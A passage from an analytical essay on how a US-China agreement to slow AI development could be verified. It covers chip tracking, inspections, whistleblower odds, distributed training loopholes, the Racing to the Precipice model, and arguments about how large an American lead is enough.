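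A developer could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, then confirming that the developer deploys the same weights. Every developer with a strong model would need its own test, and CAISI and UK AISI already release assessments far more slowly than Chinese developers release models.

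Intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other country's permission, but a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of one, which makes it hard to convince anyone else. Interviews require cooperation, but inspectors can find contradictions by asking engineers separately about the same project. An inspector who knows how training works could ask, for example, what a team did in March and who paid for the chips.

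Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knew about a secret project had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87% for a project with 200 knowledgeable staff but only 18% for one with 20. The chances would not be independent, since a government that frightened one employee would probably frighten them all. Still, a secret project involving several companies is riskier for the people running it than one involving a small team, because more people know about it. Spreading AI development across companies can also help the monitor, because people who change jobs take what they know with them.

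Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the technical methods they describe need years of research before they are ready. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, so they would be available in an emergency, but they take more work when AI development is spread across many developers.

### Twenty developers in five data centres

The number of AI developers does not determine the number of sites they use. For example, 20 developers could share 100,000 chips equally and rent all of them in five large data centres, or five developers could share the same number of chips across 20 smaller centres.

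| | 20 developers, 5 centres | 5 developers, 20 centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in each centre | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips for each developer | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of missing at least one centre | 23% | 64% |
| Chance of missing at least one developer | 64% | 23% |
| Time one developer needs for 10²⁶ operations | 700 days | 175 days |

The chances again assume that a monitor has an independent 95% chance of success with each site or developer, and the times assume V3's efficiency. An inspector counting chips would have a quarter as much work under the first arrangement, even though it has four times as many developers. The first arrangement is also safer because a developer working alone would need almost two years to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations.

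The number of developers still matters in the first arrangement. Four of them could secretly pool their chips and finish the run in 175 days, or one company could rent through several subsidiaries. An inspector at the data centre would need to know who the customers were and which were working together. The owner's billing records would help, so the inspector might learn more from five data-centre owners than from 20 customers.

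Until recently, some of the data centres renting capacity to Chinese companies were outside China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted the chips these overseas centres can use. According to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. But a government such as Malaysia's might admit inspectors to a rented data centre more readily than Beijing would admit them to one in Inner Mongolia. If Chinese developers train more at home on Chinese chips, a tracking system would also need access to Chinese chip factories, because American companies' sales records would not cover those chips.

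### Training across many small sites

Five developers in 20 centres would be even harder to inspect if they did not need large centres. Developers usually train a big model in one place because the chips must exchange enormous amounts of data. In distributed training, separate sites work on different parts of the job and exchange results over longer connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They expect developers to prefer a few big data centres when training is unrestricted, but a government trying to break an agreement would have reasons to spread the work out.

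Spreading training across many small data centres would weaken monitoring methods that depend on a site being large. Satellites are less likely to identify a modest building, and inspectors could no longer safely ignore small centres. If an agreement exempted centres with up to 5,000 chips, 20 of them could together complete 10²⁶ operations in 35 days, assuming that the distance between them did not reduce efficiency. A lower limit would partly close this loophole but add many hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses to the inspectors' list. The problem is not only theoretical, because China has a network linking computing centres in 40 cities, although its operators' claims about efficiency remain unproven for large training runs.

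Spreading chips across many sites would weaken other methods much less. Inspectors could still tell that a chip was missing wherever its owner had put it, and with a complete account of chip-hours, they could total the hours across 20 sites just as they could at one. More sites also need more technicians, any of whom might reveal the work.

Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about limiting how much data can leave a group of chips. Their example is 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data. Suppose it sends out 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, or 400,000 bytes. An update to every parameter of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is two trillion bytes. Sending it at the same speed would take 58 days, and training requires many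 such exchanges. Developers are finding ways to exchange less data, so inspectors would have to set the limit well below what training currently needs and lower it as methods improved.

Monitoring AI development would be difficult even with few developers, because a single developer can spread its training over many sites. If China's ten frontier developers merged into one, inspectors would still have to check the same sites.

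### What Beijing could check itself

China's government could do much of the monitoring inside the country. It can demand documents, enter premises and refuse licences. The internet regulator's filings deal mainly with political content, but the Commerce Ministry's new export registrations already require companies to calculate how much compute their largest models used. The government could extend that requirement to models that companies don't export.

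If Beijing wanted to keep the agreement, it would do most of the supervising of China's many AI developers itself, and foreign inspectors would check a sample of its work. Suppose China declared 400 data centres and inspectors visited 50 chosen at random. If 20 of the 400 were breaking the rules, the inspectors would have a better than 90% chance of visiting at least one of them. If only one was, the chance would be 12.5%. Sampling can therefore show whether Chinese supervision generally works, but it is poor at finding a single secret project.

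A government that wanted to cheat could give the chips to a single state laboratory or military contractor and have every commercial developer obey the rules. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main opponent is a well-resourced state like this, which is why they emphasize chips so heavily. The number of companies competing to sell chatbots hardly matters against such a government. Chip tracking and foreign intelligence would matter more than company records, and Beijing's power over its developers would make whistleblowing more dangerous. Beijing has reportedly taken some DeepSeek employees' passports, which would also make it hard for them to speak to an inspector abroad.

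The United States could cheat too, so Chinese inspectors would need the same access there. Neither side would accept inspections that let inspectors copy models or training methods, especially while American agencies accuse Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Baker and colleagues therefore favour devices that report whether a rule has been kept without revealing the weights, data or code. Both governments would have to examine the devices before trusting them.

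### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford University, presents a well-known mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. The model suggests that people are not always safer when competitors know more about each other. Baker and colleagues cite the paper to support their claim that competition can push even well-meaning developers to neglect national security risks.

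Each team in the model has a random capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

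Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader then chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The leader can take only so much care before the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With full enmity, the leader can use its whole lead for safety, but no more. This limit is close to Amodei's argument about how far democracies can slow down.

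More teams increase the danger because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. Information can also increase it, because a team that knows it has a close rival will cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to settle for an average level of caution. The table shows the results for full enmity and for capabilities that vary over a range four times as wide as the range of safety. The numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

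| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, 5 teams | Chance of disaster, 10 teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 64% |
| Everybody's capability | 45% | 65% |

Full information more than doubles the danger with five teams but makes little difference with ten, because ten teams are already taking so much risk. The result also depends on who counts as a team. If the American and Chinese governments each controlled all their own developers, there would be two teams, and the chance of disaster with full information would fall to 23%. The model therefore gives a reason to care whether Beijing can supervise its developers, even if that supervision doesn't make them easier to monitor.

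The model relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that one team wins everything and that the losers' systems can do no harm. It also assumes that more safety always reduces speed, and that teams choose their level of safety once and cannot make agreements. Each team's capability is treated as independent of the others', but Chinese developers may learn from American models through distillation, so an American slowdown could slow them too. The model also assumes that a rival's success is never worse than a disaster, though a government that feared conquest might disagree.

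Critics have also questioned the premise of a race. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that cooperating can be in competitors' interest if they trust each other, share the benefits of success and would lose little if another party cheated. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI as a race could itself encourage people to cut corners.

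The model's result about information concerns teams learning about each other's capabilities, so it is less damaging to verification than it first looks. Verification would tell teams whether a rival had kept a promise about safety. A team that learns it is close behind may be tempted to take risks, but evidence that its rival is complying can reassure it that it will not lose by being careful. If the model is even roughly right, devices that report compliance without revealing capability would be valuable for more than protecting trade secrets. Published estimates that China is four or eight months behind are about capability, which makes them the more dangerous kind of information, but an informed debate about a slowdown would be hard without them.

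### How large a lead is enough?

Qian doubts that measurements of the gap influence American policy much. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard repeatedly that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. Nobody could say how large a lead would be enough, which implied that the United States should always seek a larger one. In his essay, Amodei also calls for keeping the lead "as large as possible".

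According to Qian, people keep making the argument because they switch to another measure when they find China behind on one. Some point to inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and others to outcomes, such as sales, the spread of open-weight models and their use across the economy. Qian asks whether each advantage could change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown, and concludes that advantages in talent and electricity would not matter much.

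Surveillance gives Chinese developers less of a data advantage than many Americans assume. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, large Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their material, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. American and Chinese developers therefore begin with much the same text. Later training needs specialised examples, which raw surveillance records don't easily provide. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that this later stage will grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

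If Qian is right, a slowdown could still be unacceptable even if a perfectly accurate monitoring system showed every month that China was behind, because officials would worry about whatever the system did not measure.

But a cautious official could accept all of Qian's corrections and still refuse to slow down. The measured gap describes existing models, while the official has to worry about what China could build during the slowdown. If the American lead is six months, a Chinese developer that kept going would catch up after about six months of a complete American pause, or about a year if American developers worked at half speed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also arrived well before many specialists expected a Chinese model that good, so it is not irrational to want some margin for error.

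Monitoring could help this official by revealing violations in time to respond, which another benchmark could not do. If the American lead were six months and developers needed two months to resume full-speed training, Washington would have to discover a violation of a complete pause within four months to avoid losing the lead. With half-speed development, it would have about ten months, if returning to full speed still took two and American work continued at half speed in the meantime. A system that reliably found large undeclared training runs within three months would therefore make either kind of slowdown much less risky, even if it did not measure how good China's models were. Someone who wants the largest possible lead would still be unconvinced, because any American slowdown that China did not fully match would make the lead smaller than it could have been.
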